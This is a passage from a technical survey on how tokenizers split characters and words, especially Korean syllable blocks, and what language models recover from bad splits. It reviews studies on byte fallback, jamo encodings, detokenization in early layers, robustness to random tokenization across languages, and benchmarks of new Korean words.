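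Byte fallback loses no information, but the model must also learn how bytes form characters. How well it has learned this is easiest to measure in the text it generates. Moon, Hiraoka and Okazaki trained small translation models with Llama 2's tokenizer, and 1,522 of 5,000 Korean outputs contained byte sequences that are not valid text, compared with 136 for Japanese. When they repacked the bits so that neighbouring characters no longer repeated the same first six bits, the Korean failures fell to 121.

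Moon, Oba and colleagues trained a 355-million-parameter model on English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, limiting its vocabulary to 8,000 entries so that it would often fall back to bytes. They then gave it sentences cut off partway through the bytes of a character outside the vocabulary. The model nearly always continued with plausible bytes but produced the intended character only 60.3 percent of the time.

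In 51 failures, the model gave the correct completion a higher total probability than its own answer but picked a wrong next byte. After EC, which begins many Korean blocks, the wrong byte was always 97. Blocks that start with EC 97 include 에 "at" and 었, a past-tense ending, which are among the most common in the language. The model apparently chose the byte that usually follows EC, regardless of the sentence.

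In the same test on ten open models, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters produced valid text 89.8 percent of the time but the right character only 0.5 percent of the time, while the older Llama 2 produced the right character 33.1 percent of the time. Moon and colleagues attribute this difference to practice, because a model with a small vocabulary has to spell characters in bytes throughout its training. A model with a large vocabulary has single tokens for most of these characters and almost never has to spell them, so little can be inferred about its normal writing from its low score.

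### Tokens that hold part of a character

Byte-level BPE merges bytes by frequency, so a token can end in the middle of a character. In *UTF-8 Plumbing*, Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) show how GPT-4's tokenizer splits the first word of the Rigveda, अग्निमीळे (*agnimīḷe*, "I praise Agni"). The first letter, अ, is encoded as the bytes E0 A4 85, which the tokenizer splits into two tokens, E0 A4 and 85. A later token contains a complete vowel sign (E0 A4 BF) and the first two bytes of the next letter (E0 A4).

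Byte pair encoding naturally produces tokens that cross character boundaries. Almost every Devanagari character begins with the bytes E0 A4 or E0 A5, so E0 A4 very often follows a common vowel sign, and merging the two saves tokens. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) cites a count by Land and Arnett, who found 874 tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that cross a character boundary. A tokenizer that Land and Arnett trained only on Thai had 42,831 tokens that mix whole and partial characters, because later merges built on a few bad early ones.

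Firestone and colleagues prove that any vocabulary with even one token that is not valid text by itself can produce invalid text. The practical problems they document are in the software that runs the model. Several widely used programs converted each token to text as it arrived, so they displayed a replacement symbol (�) when a character was incomplete. Programs can avoid this by waiting for the remaining bytes. These findings don't show that a model misunderstands a character it receives in two parts.

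### The border inside a Korean block

Korean letters, called jamo, are grouped into syllable blocks. Each block has an initial consonant, a vowel and, optionally, a final consonant. There are 19 initials, 21 vowels and 27 finals. Counting an empty final position as a 28th option gives 19 × 21 × 28 = 11,172 possible blocks.

Many Korean endings are whole blocks, so a tokenizer can separate them by cutting between blocks. *An Empirical Study of Tokenization Strategies for Various Korean NLP Tasks* (2020) gives the sentence 나랑 쇼핑하자, "let's go shopping, you and me". Its morphemes are 나 "me", 랑 "with", 쇼핑 "shopping", 하 "do" and 자 "let's". An ordinary BPE tokenizer produced 나랑, 쇼, 핑하 and 자, which joins the second half of "shopping" to "do". This is the same type of boundary error as the Turkish ones, and cutting between 핑 and 하 would avoid it.

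The verb 가- (*ga*), "go", is different because its ending can share a block with the stem. To say "a person who went", Korean adds the ending ㄴ (*n*), which has no vowel and so cannot form its own block. It takes the last position in the stem's block instead, giving 간 사람 (*gan saram*). A tokenizer that works with whole characters treats 가 and 간 as no more related than any other two blocks, and 간 is also the ordinary word for "liver".

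Byte tokens reveal the ending only by accident, as with 가 and 간, which differ only in their last byte.

| Stem | Bytes | Stem with ㄴ | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 가 "go" | EA B0 80 | 간 | EA B0 84 |
| 하 "do" | ED 95 98 | 한 | ED 95 9C |
| 주 "give" | EC A3 BC | 준 | EC A4 80 |

The same ending, a final ㄴ, appears as the byte 84 in one syllable, as 9C in another and, after "give", as a change in two bytes. Unicode numbers the syllable blocks in groups of 28, one group for each combination of initial consonant and vowel, while UTF-8 changes the second byte after every 64 characters. Because 64 is not a multiple of 28, the groups start at different points in the 64-character cycle, and no byte consistently represents a final ㄴ.

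Changes of this kind are common in Korean inflection. In *SCRIPT*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) examined a Korean corpus of three million words in which experts had marked the morphemes. Of the characters that differed from the word's dictionary form, 92.75 percent differed in only some of their jamo. One example is 했 "did", in which the stem 하 and the past-tense ending 었 have contracted into one block. The percentage excludes endings that follow the stem as separate blocks, so it doesn't measure how much of Korean grammar is hidden inside blocks.

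Even when the jamo are hidden, a model can learn a block as common as 했 as a whole, just as it learns "went" in English without finding "go" inside it. Hidden jamo should cause more problems with rare verbs, whose forms with and without ㄴ may each occur only a few times, and with the blends and abbreviations that Korean speakers make by moving jamo between blocks.

### Tokens and modules built on jamo

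The direct remedy is to replace each block with its letters, called jamo. 간 becomes ㄱ, ㅏ, ㄴ, and the ending ㄴ is a separate token. The jamo need dedicated tokens because a single letter is no shorter than a block in UTF-8. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021), a paper on the Korean model HyperCLOVA, notes that ㅎ, 하 and 한 each become three bytes. Three separate jamo would therefore take nine bytes.

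Using only jamo as tokens can make a model worse. In *KOMBO*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026, first released in 2024) trained nine versions of the same Korean model, each with different tokens. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the version with ordinary subword tokens got 73.3 percent right and the jamo version got 64.7 percent. The jamo model has to assemble every syllable itself and process about three tokens for each syllable block.

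KOMBO, the model the paper proposes, takes jamo as input but does most of its computation on blocks. Each block is represented by three symbols, with an empty symbol for a missing final consonant. The model adds the vectors of the initial consonant and the vowel, combines the result with the vector of the final consonant, and passes one vector per block to its main layers. It scored 73.8 percent on the same test, level with the best alternative, which first divides words into morphemes. On a reading test that required exact answers, it scored 77.5 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for subword tokens.

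KOMBO's advantage was larger on text with typing errors that replaced letters with their keyboard neighbours. At an error rate of 40 percent, KOMBO scored 68.1 and the subword model 61.8. A wrong letter changes one of KOMBO's three symbols, whereas it may cause a subword tokenizer to split the whole word differently. When the errors swapped adjacent letters instead, both models scored about 55 percent.

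KOMBO has to be trained from scratch, but SCRIPT, a module by the same group, adds jamo to an existing model. The model keeps its tokenizer and token vectors. The module splits the blocks in each token into jamo, combines them into a second vector in the same order that KOMBO uses, and mixes it with the original. The module is trained while the model is fine-tuned for a particular task, with no further pretraining.

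The researchers added the module to four Korean models, the largest of them EXAONE 3.5 with 2.4 billion parameters. On nine tests of understanding, the average gain was at most 1.6 points. Some scores didn't change, and one fell by 0.1. Gains were larger on writing tasks. In a task that asks for a sentence built from given morphemes, the overlap between EXAONE's word pairs and those of the reference sentences rose from 62.3 to 71.0. In correcting the mistakes of Korean learners, many of them in particles and verb endings, models with the module beat the best model without it by more than 3.2 points on average. The letters inside a block matter most in these writing tasks, which supports the explanation. It is unclear whether much larger models would gain anything, since they may have learned the same relations from more text.

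### Experiments with other encodings

Another approach keeps the characters but changes how they are encoded as bytes. UTF-16, an alternative to UTF-8, stores the sixteen bits of a Korean block directly in two bytes, without markers, so 강 is AC 15. However, English letters also take two bytes, rather than one. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, by two Samsung researchers, proposes keeping UTF-8 for characters that it stores in one or two bytes and using UTF-16 for the rest. This requires 256 additional byte tokens to keep the two kinds of byte distinct.

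How much the mixed encoding shortens text depends on how often the tokenizer falls back to bytes. For models that read bytes directly, it shortened the text by 29 to 33 percent in all 39 languages of the test set that mostly use three-byte characters. After BPE, little of this reduction remained for well-covered languages. With a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, the number of tokens in Chinese, Japanese and Korean changed by less than 0.3 percent. But Santali, an Indian language whose script was rare in the tokenizer's training data, went from 341 tokens per sentence to 223. The mixed encoding also let a model process Amharic prompts 45 percent faster when its tokenizer had been trained on six other languages.

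The models predicted unseen text almost equally well under both encodings, and differences on question sets were small and went in both directions. With 182 million parameters, the models scored 34 percent on a test with three possible answers and 24 percent on one with four, which is close to guessing, so these tests could hardly have shown a larger difference. At least one large system, ERNIE 5.0, already uses UTF-16 for its byte fallback.

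Jang, Arnett and Blevins (2026), in *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?*, published in November, designed an experiment to find out whether encoding affects quality. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on Korean, Chinese, Tamil or Georgian text, with 38 combinations of language and encoding and five training runs for each. Every model of a language saw the same text once, about six billion characters. None used BPE, so the encoding alone determined the tokens. Some of the Korean encodings were:

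| Encoding | Tokens per block | Different tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole blocks | 1 | 11,172 |
| UTF-16 | 2 | 256 |
| Jamo, without a symbol for an empty final | 2 or 3 | 67 |
| UTF-8 | 3 | 68 |
| Jamo, always three | 3 | 68 |
| Pieces of two binary digits | 8 | 4 |

Jang and colleagues measured how well a model predicted each character of unseen text, averaging the results so that rare characters counted as much as common ones. In Chinese and Korean, shorter encodings gave better predictions, with correlations between length and error of 0.91 and 0.69. Tamil and Georgian showed no significant relation, although the longest encoding was about eight times as long as the shortest in Tamil and seven times in Georgian. Jang and colleagues suggest that this is because a Chinese character or Korean block carries a lot of information, while a Tamil or Georgian character usually stands for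 one consonant or vowel. They compared only four languages, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

Korean jamo with a fixed length of three broke the pattern, giving the best predictions of all, even better than whole blocks, although it is as long as UTF-8. Both encodings have three tokens per block and 68 different tokens. They differ mainly in that jamo splits the block into its letters, while UTF-8 splits it at arbitrary points. This is the clearest evidence that it matters where a block is split. Variable-length jamo uses the same letters but did no better than its length would predict, so the letters seem to help only if the model can always determine its position in the block.

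The result applies to models trained on one language without BPE and tested only on prediction. It does not conflict with the KOMBO study, where the plain jamo model did worse than subword tokens, because Jang and colleagues did not test subword tokens.

Kim's October experiment concerns models that read bytes and group them into larger units. A small component decides after each byte whether a unit ends there, and in some designs it has access to only one byte ahead. For Korean in UTF-8, that next byte is nearly useless, because the first byte of a block has only four possible values, EA to ED. UTF-16 can store a block's two bytes with the more informative one first, so that 강 becomes 15 AC. Kim trained small networks to reproduce the cuts that Qwen3's tokenizer makes between characters, with three runs per setting. The table gives errors per 1,000 characters.

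| Encoding | What the network sees | Korean | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTF-8 | next byte | 54.4 | 118.7 |
| UTF-16, 강 as AC 15 | next byte | 25.4 | 109.9 |
| UTF-16, 강 as 15 AC | next byte | 14.7 | 38.8 |
| UTF-8 | whole next character | 11.1 | 35.6 |
| UTF-16, 강 as 15 AC | whole next character | 10.6 | 33.1 |

Putting the more informative byte first reduced UTF-16 errors by 42 percent in Korean and 65 percent in Japanese. Giving the network the whole next character as input reduced UTF-8 errors by about 80 percent in Korean and 70 percent in Japanese, which left little difference between the encodings. The choice of encoding therefore matters mainly for designs that cannot look that far ahead. The network's target was the splits made by an existing tokenizer, so a low error rate means that it copied those splits closely, including any mistakes.

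### Kana, Ethiopic, Cherokee and Inuktitut

In other syllabic scripts, the boundary between meaningful parts of a word can also fall inside a character. In Japanese, 書く (*kaku*) is "write" and 書かない (*kakanai*) is "not write". Linguists usually take the stem to be *kak-*, which ends in the middle of く (*ku*) and か (*ka*). In Amharic, "house" is ቤት (*bet*) and "the house" is ቤቱ (*betu*). The article is the vowel *u*, which appears only as a change from ት to ቱ. In Cherokee, ᎨᎦ (*gega*) means "I am going" and ᎮᎦ (*hega*) means "you are going", so the consonant of the first character marks the person.

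The jamo remedy does not work directly for these scripts, because Unicode defines how to split a Korean block into jamo but has no rule for separating the consonant from the vowel in their characters. A developer would have to write one, for example a rule that converts the text to Latin letters.

Evidence on kana is limited to side results. Moon, Oba and colleagues found that their model learned to write valid Japanese characters earlier than Korean or Chinese ones. They attribute this partly to kana's regular bytes, which all begin with E3, and partly to the test, which had 36 Japanese characters and 256 each for the other two languages. Jang and colleagues did not include Japanese, so they did not test whether splitting kana into consonant and vowel would help as jamo do.

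The studies of Ethiopic measure fragmentation, such as the heavy byte fallback that Zhang and colleagues counted in Amharic. Amharic and Tigrinya, which share the script, are among the languages in which Qwen3's tokenizer most often cuts inside characters. Kim examined a version of Qwen3 that other researchers had converted to read bytes, and found that it kept at least 97 percent of the old tokenizer's cuts in each of 18 such languages. The converted model kept these cuts because it had learned to group bytes by imitating them. These studies do not report how well models understand Amharic words whose endings are hidden in a vowel.

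Cherokee and Inuktitut are missing from FLORES-200, the collection of translated sentences that the encoding experiments used to compare languages, so their token counts have to be calculated from the encoding instead. Both scripts take three bytes per character, so a tokenizer with no merges for Cherokee turns the two characters of ᎨᎦ into six tokens. The experiments don't show how well a model understands either language.

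## What models recover after a bad split

Splitting Turkish *kazanan* "acquiring" into kaz "goose" and anan does harm only if the model fails to combine the two tokens into the right word. A model processes its token vectors in a series of layers (the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 32). In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a feed-forward step transforms each token's vector separately. Researchers call the combining detokenization, and much of it seems to happen in the first few layers. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives an early example, in which neurons responded to "Libertarian" although the tokenizer had split it into Libert+arian.

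### How a split word becomes one vector

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how 12 models rebuild split words, examining Llama 2 in the most detail. They took English words that the tokenizer keeps whole, such as *poor*, and fed them to the model as two tokens, po+or. To measure how well the model rebuilt each word, they took the cosine of the angle between the vector at the last piece, late in the network, and the vector for the whole word. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The split po+or scores 0.91, while err+or, for *error*, scores 0.48.

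After splits with low scores, the model's most likely next token differs more often from the one it predicts after the whole word. The two matched in 78 percent of cases for the fifth of splits with the highest scores, and in 24 percent for the lowest fifth.

A split at a morpheme border can be harder for a model to recover from than a split inside a stem. When *advanced* is split as ad+vanced, Llama 2 predicts almost the same continuations as it does for the whole word. When it is split at the morpheme border, as advance+d, Llama 2 predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the final d as the start of a new word such as *draft* or *diet*. This is some evidence against the idea that tokens should follow morphemes, but it is a single example.

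To find out how the model combines the pieces of a split word, Busigin and Pinter copied internal vectors from one run of the model into another. The splits po+or and err+or end in the same token, so any difference at that token must come from the piece before it. Copying the attention output at "or" from the *poor* run into the *error* run in the network's second layer moved the result 53 percent of the way towards *poor*, averaged over about 6,400 such pairs. In pairs that share their first piece, such as fo+lder and fo+od, copying the attention output did almost nothing, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53 percent of the gap. Attention therefore brings information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward step merges the two. When they copied attention outputs between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", the effect was about an eighth as large.

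Longer words take a few more layers to complete. Two-piece words were mostly complete by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6, with the middle pieces passing information along. The number of layers also depended on how a model represents the order of its tokens. Models with rotary encoding, which makes the distance between two tokens easy to compute, needed one to five layers, while older designs that learn a separate vector for each position needed five to ten.

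The rebuilt word affects what the model does next. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split the names of countries in two and asked Llama 2 for their capitals. It answered 88 percent correctly. When they deleted the feed-forward outputs that carried the country's name, in about 5 percent of the layers, accuracy fell to 41 percent. Deleting the same number of random outputs lowered it only to 74 percent.

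Kaplan and colleagues interpret the feed-forward step as a lookup in an "inner lexicon", a store of words much larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. Busigin and Pinter dispute the lookup part. When they scaled the feed-forward output up and down, the quality of the rebuilt word changed smoothly, whereas a lookup should either find the word or miss it. The disagreement matters for rare words, because a network that computes a vector from the pieces might still get an approximate meaning for a word it has not stored, while a lookup would fail.

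Models may also differ in how they combine pieces. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, added the vectors of two pieces, applied the same rotation for every word, and tested whether the result was closest to the vector of the correct whole word. This worked well throughout the network in Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, but in Llama 3 only if the model had processed both pieces together. The sums were more accurate for words with internal structure, such as *prepared* and *hotpot*, than for simple roots such as *progress*. Agglutinative languages could therefore benefit, but the test used only English.

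### Words the model may not have learned

Busigin and Pinter could study only words that have their own token, because that token provides the reference vector they needed. Rare words, technical terms and names usually don't have their own token, and Busigin and Pinter call it an open question whether the same mechanism handles them.

Kaplan and colleagues got around this by taking the vector at a word's last piece, inserting it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word twice, and checking whether the model spelled out the original. For English words that the tokenizer always splits, Llama 2 reproduced 77.4 percent from at least one layer's vector. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the other 22.6 percent may be missing from the model's inner lexicon. Rarity is a natural explanation. However, failing this test doesn't prove that the model misread a word, since it could also keep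 the word's meaning spread over several vectors.

Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, used a similar method beyond English. They found that models merge pieces step by step. When the tokenizer splits the name *Layla* into L+ay+la, the model forms "Lay" at the second piece in the first layer, then completes the name in the fifth. They saw this pattern in several languages, including English and Gujarati.

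They then added the rebuilt words to the vocabulary, using the model's internal vectors as starting values. In several languages with non-Latin scripts, this beat simpler starting values, such as the average of the pieces' vectors, by about 20 points on tests of topic classification and reading. It worked poorly in languages that the main model, Qwen3-30B, does not officially support, such as Amharic. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the model's internal vectors are weaker there because it had little training in those languages. The evidence is indirect, but it is consistent with the Turkish results of Ismayilzada and colleagues, in which GPT-4 did much worse with invented stems than with real ones. Together, the results suggest that models are best at rebuilding words they have seen often.

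### The same text with different tokens

None of these experiments measures how much a bad split lowers performance on an ordinary task. Until about 2024, many researchers argued that tokenization hides the spelling of words and makes models brittle, while others found that token vectors do encode letters, especially in larger models. The cleanest way to measure the effect is to keep the text identical and change only its tokens. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this on 20 English benchmarks in *Broken Tokens?*, replacing the canonical tokenization of each prompt with a random finer one or with single characters.

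| Model | Performance kept, random split | Performance kept, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

English performance held up well in the best model and less well in the weakest. All three models had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. Before that stage, models given text in single characters produced nonsense such as "I aam glade tio hear".

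Llama-3.1-8B apparently understood oddly split words, since it could repeat them about 90 percent of the time both before and after instruction tuning. But when asked which of two words was misspelled, it could not tell an oddly split correct word from a real misspelling. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the untuned model treats the text as full of typing errors and continues in the same style, while the tuned model answers fluently anyway.

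In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the internal vectors of models that receive text as single letters. They counted how many of the normal tokens they could recover from the vectors in the best layer, and compared this with the models' loss of accuracy on four English question sets.

| Model | Normal tokens recovered | Accuracy lost, in points |
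|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96–97% | 3.5–7.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51–55% | 2.3–9.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56–71% | 30.8–35.8 |

Deleting the recovered words from the early layers lowered accuracy substantially, so the models rely on them. But Llama recovered more than Qwen and still lost far more accuracy, so the amount recovered does not explain the differences between models. Timing may be part of the reason, because Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest too late to help.

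### Twenty-seven languages

Ghosh and Jyothi (July 2026) extended the test beyond English in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. For a text x, they define T(x) as the set of all sequences of vocabulary entries that spell x exactly, including the canonical tokenization. A model f is invariant to tokenization if f(t₁) ≈ f(t₂) for any t₁ and t₂ in T(x). Every sequence in T(x) spells the same text, so any systematic difference in the output must come from the tokens.

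With the toy Turkish vocabulary of 29 letters plus ev, er and ler, T(*evler*) has six members, because the first part can be ev or e+v and the rest can be ler, l+er or l+e+r. For a real sentence the set is too large to list, so Ghosh and Jyothi draw random members from it. Their program builds a tokenization from left to right and weights each possible next token by the number of ways to finish the text after it. After ev, it picks l with probability 2/3 and ler with probability 1/3, because l leaves two ways to finish and ler leaves one. Each of the six tokenizations then has a 1/6 chance of being drawn.

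They applied this to whole prompts, including the questions and answer choices, in six tasks. In two of the tasks, the model gives short answers to maths problems or to questions about a passage. The other four are multiple-choice tests. The drops in the table are relative, so a fall from 80 to 72 percent correct counts as a 10 percent drop.

| Model | Average drop, random split | Average drop, single characters |
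|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B lost about 12 percent in Zheng and colleagues' English tests, half as much as here. The benchmarks and sampling differ, but the results by language support the comparison. On a set of science questions, Qwen3-8B kept nearly all of its accuracy in English even when words were split almost into single characters, but it lost more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian.

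Ghosh and Jyothi report larger drops where tokens per word are higher. Their regressions show this most directly in English and Chinese, where models were more likely to answer a question incorrectly under a random split if it had more tokens per word. The link was much weaker in Italian and Basque. They report regressions for only these four languages, and each regression compares questions within one language, so the pattern across languages is less certain than the overall drop. A separate test, which used the models' sentence vectors to match sentences with their translations, complicates the pattern further because the languages with the largest drops included well-resourced European ones.

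Random splits also make a prompt longer, which could hurt performance by itself. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore repeated the science questions with alternative tokenizations at most 5 percent longer than the canonical one, and concluded that the gap largely persists. Their figures seem to support a weaker conclusion, since the average loss was about 2.8 points, compared with 6.5 points for Qwen3-8B under unrestricted random splits. Hungarian lost 7.8 points, Arabic 5.3 and Basque 4.5, while English and Chinese lost almost nothing. The loss may be smaller partly because a tokenization of nearly the same length usually leaves most tokens unchanged.

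### What a drop in accuracy means

The 27 languages do not include Bengali, Gujarati, Armenian, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil or Telugu, because only Gemma could be tested meaningfully on them. Llama does not officially support any of the nine, and Qwen's canonical tokenization of them is already close to single characters, so there is little left to split. With Qwen's vocabulary, many Armenian sentences have only one possible tokenization, and a typical Gujarati sentence has about 13, compared with about 10⁶⁰ with Gemma's.

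Random splits of the Gujarati science questions were almost the same as Qwen's normal split, so the small drop in its accuracy, from 54.3 to 52.6 percent, doesn't show that the model is robust. Gemma's tokenizer leaves more room for random splits to differ from the normal one, and its accuracy in Bengali fell from 65.6 to 53.8 percent. Because random splits change so little in the languages that Qwen's tokenizer fragments most, the averages for the 27 languages leave them out.

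A large drop in accuracy on random splits shows that the model depends on the split it saw in training, but not that this split is harmful. Even a model whose tokenizer split every Turkish word exactly at its morpheme boundaries would probably lose accuracy on random splits, because it would never have seen them. To show harm, an experiment would have to find another split on which the model does better than on the normal one.

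Zheng and colleagues found such cases in English. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100+000+0. When they grouped the digits from the right, as people do, accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent, with no retraining. Splitting the input into single characters raised accuracy at matching program code to a description from 68.6 to 82.9 percent. In the 27-language study, neither random nor single-character splits beat the normal split on average, but random splits are seldom good ones. The study did not test splits at morpheme boundaries, and even those would be unfamiliar to a model trained on other splits, as advance+d was.

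### Training on varied tokenizations

If models misread bad splits because they are unfamiliar, training on many different splits should help. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model and English word puzzles, such as counting or detecting the letters in a word. After fine-tuning on canonical splits, the model's accuracy fell by 29.8 percent when the test questions were split randomly. After fine-tuning on varied splits, its accuracy stayed almost constant however finely the text was split, and it did not drop on canonical splits.

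Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned on 1,116 English science questions and tested in all the languages they studied. Some versions of the training data repeated each question with its canonical tokenization, and others gave each question many different tokenizations. The best scheme spread these alternatives evenly in length, from nearly canonical to about three times as long as the canonical version. The table shows average accuracy across languages, with 30 copies of each question in the two fine-tuned versions.

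| Training | Normal split | Random split | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| Canonical copies only | 81.2% | 73.7% | 9.4% |
| Varied tokenizations | 81.8% | 74.8% | 8.6% |

Ghosh and Jyothi call fine-tuning on varied splits an effective mitigation. It raised accuracy on every kind of split, even in languages absent from the fine-tuning data, but the model depended on its usual split about as much as before. Most of the gain came from repeating the data, since plain copies with the usual split achieved much of it. The varied splits mainly kept the accuracy gap between the usual split and the others from widening.

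Differences in training and testing could explain why the two studies got different results. Steger and colleagues trained on about 10,000 examples, each with ten random splits, and tested on the same kind of puzzle in the same language. A small set of English questions may be too little to teach a model to reassemble Hungarian words. Fine-tuning on varied splits in the affected languages would test the repair more fairly.

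### Spelling and other tasks below the token

A model can recover a word's meaning without having easy access to its letters. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tests how well models handle individual characters in ten practical tasks, including hiding the digits of a phone number, reading a map drawn in symbols and undoing a cipher. The tasks require only simple reasoning, so failures should mostly reflect trouble with characters. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for four of the nine models tested, all from 2025 or earlier. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

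| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a text as a log of keystrokes | 86 | 95 | 90 | 99 |
| Rebuild a text from a keystroke log | 0 | 94 | 0 | 100 |
| Hide sensitive numbers | 54 | 96 | 59 | 98 |
| Encode and decode ciphers | 30 | 43 | 25 | 40 |

The reasoning models do better because they spell out tokens letter by letter in their intermediate steps, which takes many more tokens. On the keystroke tasks, DeepSeek-V3 used 21 tokens on average and DeepSeek-R1 used about 2,100. When Hou and colleagues gave another reasoning model, o4-mini, a smaller budget for these steps, its accuracy fell sharply on many tasks. Models with 7 to 32 billion parameters did poorly on most tasks, and extra reasoning often made the smallest models' answers worse.

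Hou and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict how often each letter occurs in a word from the vector at the word's last token in Qwen2.5-7B. The predictions became much more accurate within the first two or three layers, about where other studies find that the pieces merge. The classifiers did best on normal words and symbols, worse on words with typing errors and worst on random letters. So the network keeps some spelling information along with the meaning, and more of it for familiar words. In Korean, that information would matter for grammatical endings as well as for puzzles.

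## New words and abbreviations

Language models interpret a word split into several tokens best when they have seen it often in training, and they have rarely or never seen neologisms (recently coined words). The tokenizer is unlikely to have a single token for a new word, so it usually splits the word into pieces that the model has seldom seen together. Speakers also often shorten new words, which removes letters that would identify the source words. In an agglutinative language, grammatical endings are then added to the shortened word.

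### Three shortened Korean words

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *KoNeoBench*, a set of tests on new Korean words, use these three among their examples.

| Word | Meaning | Source words | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 갑분싸 (*gapbunssa*) | sudden awkward silence | 갑자기 "suddenly", 분위기 "mood", 싸하다 "feel chilly" | the first syllable of each |
| 호캉스 (*hokangseu*) | a staycation at a hotel | 호텔 "hotel", 바캉스 "holiday", from French *vacances* | the first syllable of one, the last two of the other |
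| 단마토 (*danmato*) | sweet tomato | 달다 "be sweet", 토마토 "tomato" | 단, the form that 달다 takes before a noun, and the last two syllables of "tomato" |

Suppose a tokenizer cuts 갑분싸 into 갑, 분 and 싸. The cuts fall exactly on the borders between the three source words, but the pieces don't give the meaning. 분 is also the word for "minute", and 싸 is the stem of "be cheap". Many Korean words begin with each of these syllables, and the abbreviation doesn't show which three it shortens. Turkish *kazanan* "acquiring" is easier than an abbreviation because a correct cut leaves the whole stem *kazan*, which also appears in other words in the model's training data.

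호캉스 gives a reader more clues to its meaning, because hardly any Korean word contains 캉스 except 바캉스 and the blends made from it. Some fragments like this come to work like suffixes. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026), another benchmark of new Korean words, mentions -린이, cut from 어린이 "child", which now forms words for novices.

Splitting 단마토 between characters cannot isolate the stem of "sweet", 달. Before a noun, the stem drops its final ㄹ and takes the ending ㄴ, giving 단. As with 가 and 간, this change happens inside one syllable block.

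Korean particles, which mark a noun's role in the sentence, add a second difficulty because they attach to the noun without a space. The particle 를 marks the object of a verb, so "staycation" as an object is 호캉스를. A reader has to find the border between the source words (호 and 캉스) and the border between the noun and its particle (캉스 and 를). A tokenizer that merges by frequency could easily join 스 and 를, because common forms such as 버스를 "bus" and 뉴스를 "news" end in 스를. The cut 호+캉+스를 would miss the border before the particle and split 캉스, the shortened word for "holiday".

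A sentence in the KoNeoBench data contains 오하운이. The word 오하운 (*ohaun*) abbreviates 오늘 하루 운동, roughly "today's exercise", and means the habit of working out every day. The particle 이 marks it as the subject. But 운이 can also be read as 운, "luck", plus the same particle, so a reader who splits the word before 운 would misread the sentence as being about luck.

Particles and endings make new words hard to find. Lee and colleagues searched five years of newspaper text for forms missing from the standard dictionary and got 1,627,371 candidates. Most were fragments, misspellings or failed analyses, and 1,269 remained after filtering and expert review. The experts found another 516 by looking for phrases such as "a neologism called", for a total of 1,785.

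### Earlier tests

The problem is older than large language models. *Look It Up* (2020), a paper on Chinese–English translation, describes a system whose vocabulary lacked 火药 (*huǒyào*, "gunpowder"). BPE split the word into 火 "fire" and 药 "drug", two very common words, and the system translated them separately. Adding a dictionary to the training text didn't help, but a version that looked up unknown words in the dictionary while translating got it right. The split fell between two morphemes, so the error came from treating a compound as the sum of its parts.

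Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024) collected about 2,500 English neologisms, mostly from 2020 to 2023, for *NEO-BENCH*. Models were worse at predicting text that contained these words and at tasks that used them. Translation was especially hard because a new word often has no equivalent in the other language and must be paraphrased. Results also varied with how a word was built. Zheng and colleagues warned that the list would go out of date as newer models were trained on text containing the words. A fixed list therefore can't show whether a model learned a word in training or worked out its meaning, unless each word has a date to compare with the end of the model's training data.

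### Naming the source words

Lee and colleagues tested nine models on four tasks. In the first, the model filled a gap in a news sentence by choosing from five new words, of which one was correct, one was close but wrong, and three were chosen at random. In the second, it named the source words of 396 blends and abbreviations. In the third, it gave a word's category, and in the fourth, it wrote a dictionary-style definition, which another model scored out of ten. The table shows six of the nine models and the average of all nine.

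| Model | Gap filled correctly, word alone (%) | Gap filled correctly, word with particle (%) | Source words named (F1) | Definition, word alone | Definition, with a usage sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.2 | 63.0 | 49.96 | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 43.78 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Solar Pro3 | 44.3 | 41.8 | 32.90 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 52.9 | 50.8 | 24.08 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
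| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.4 | 46.6 | 23.62 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
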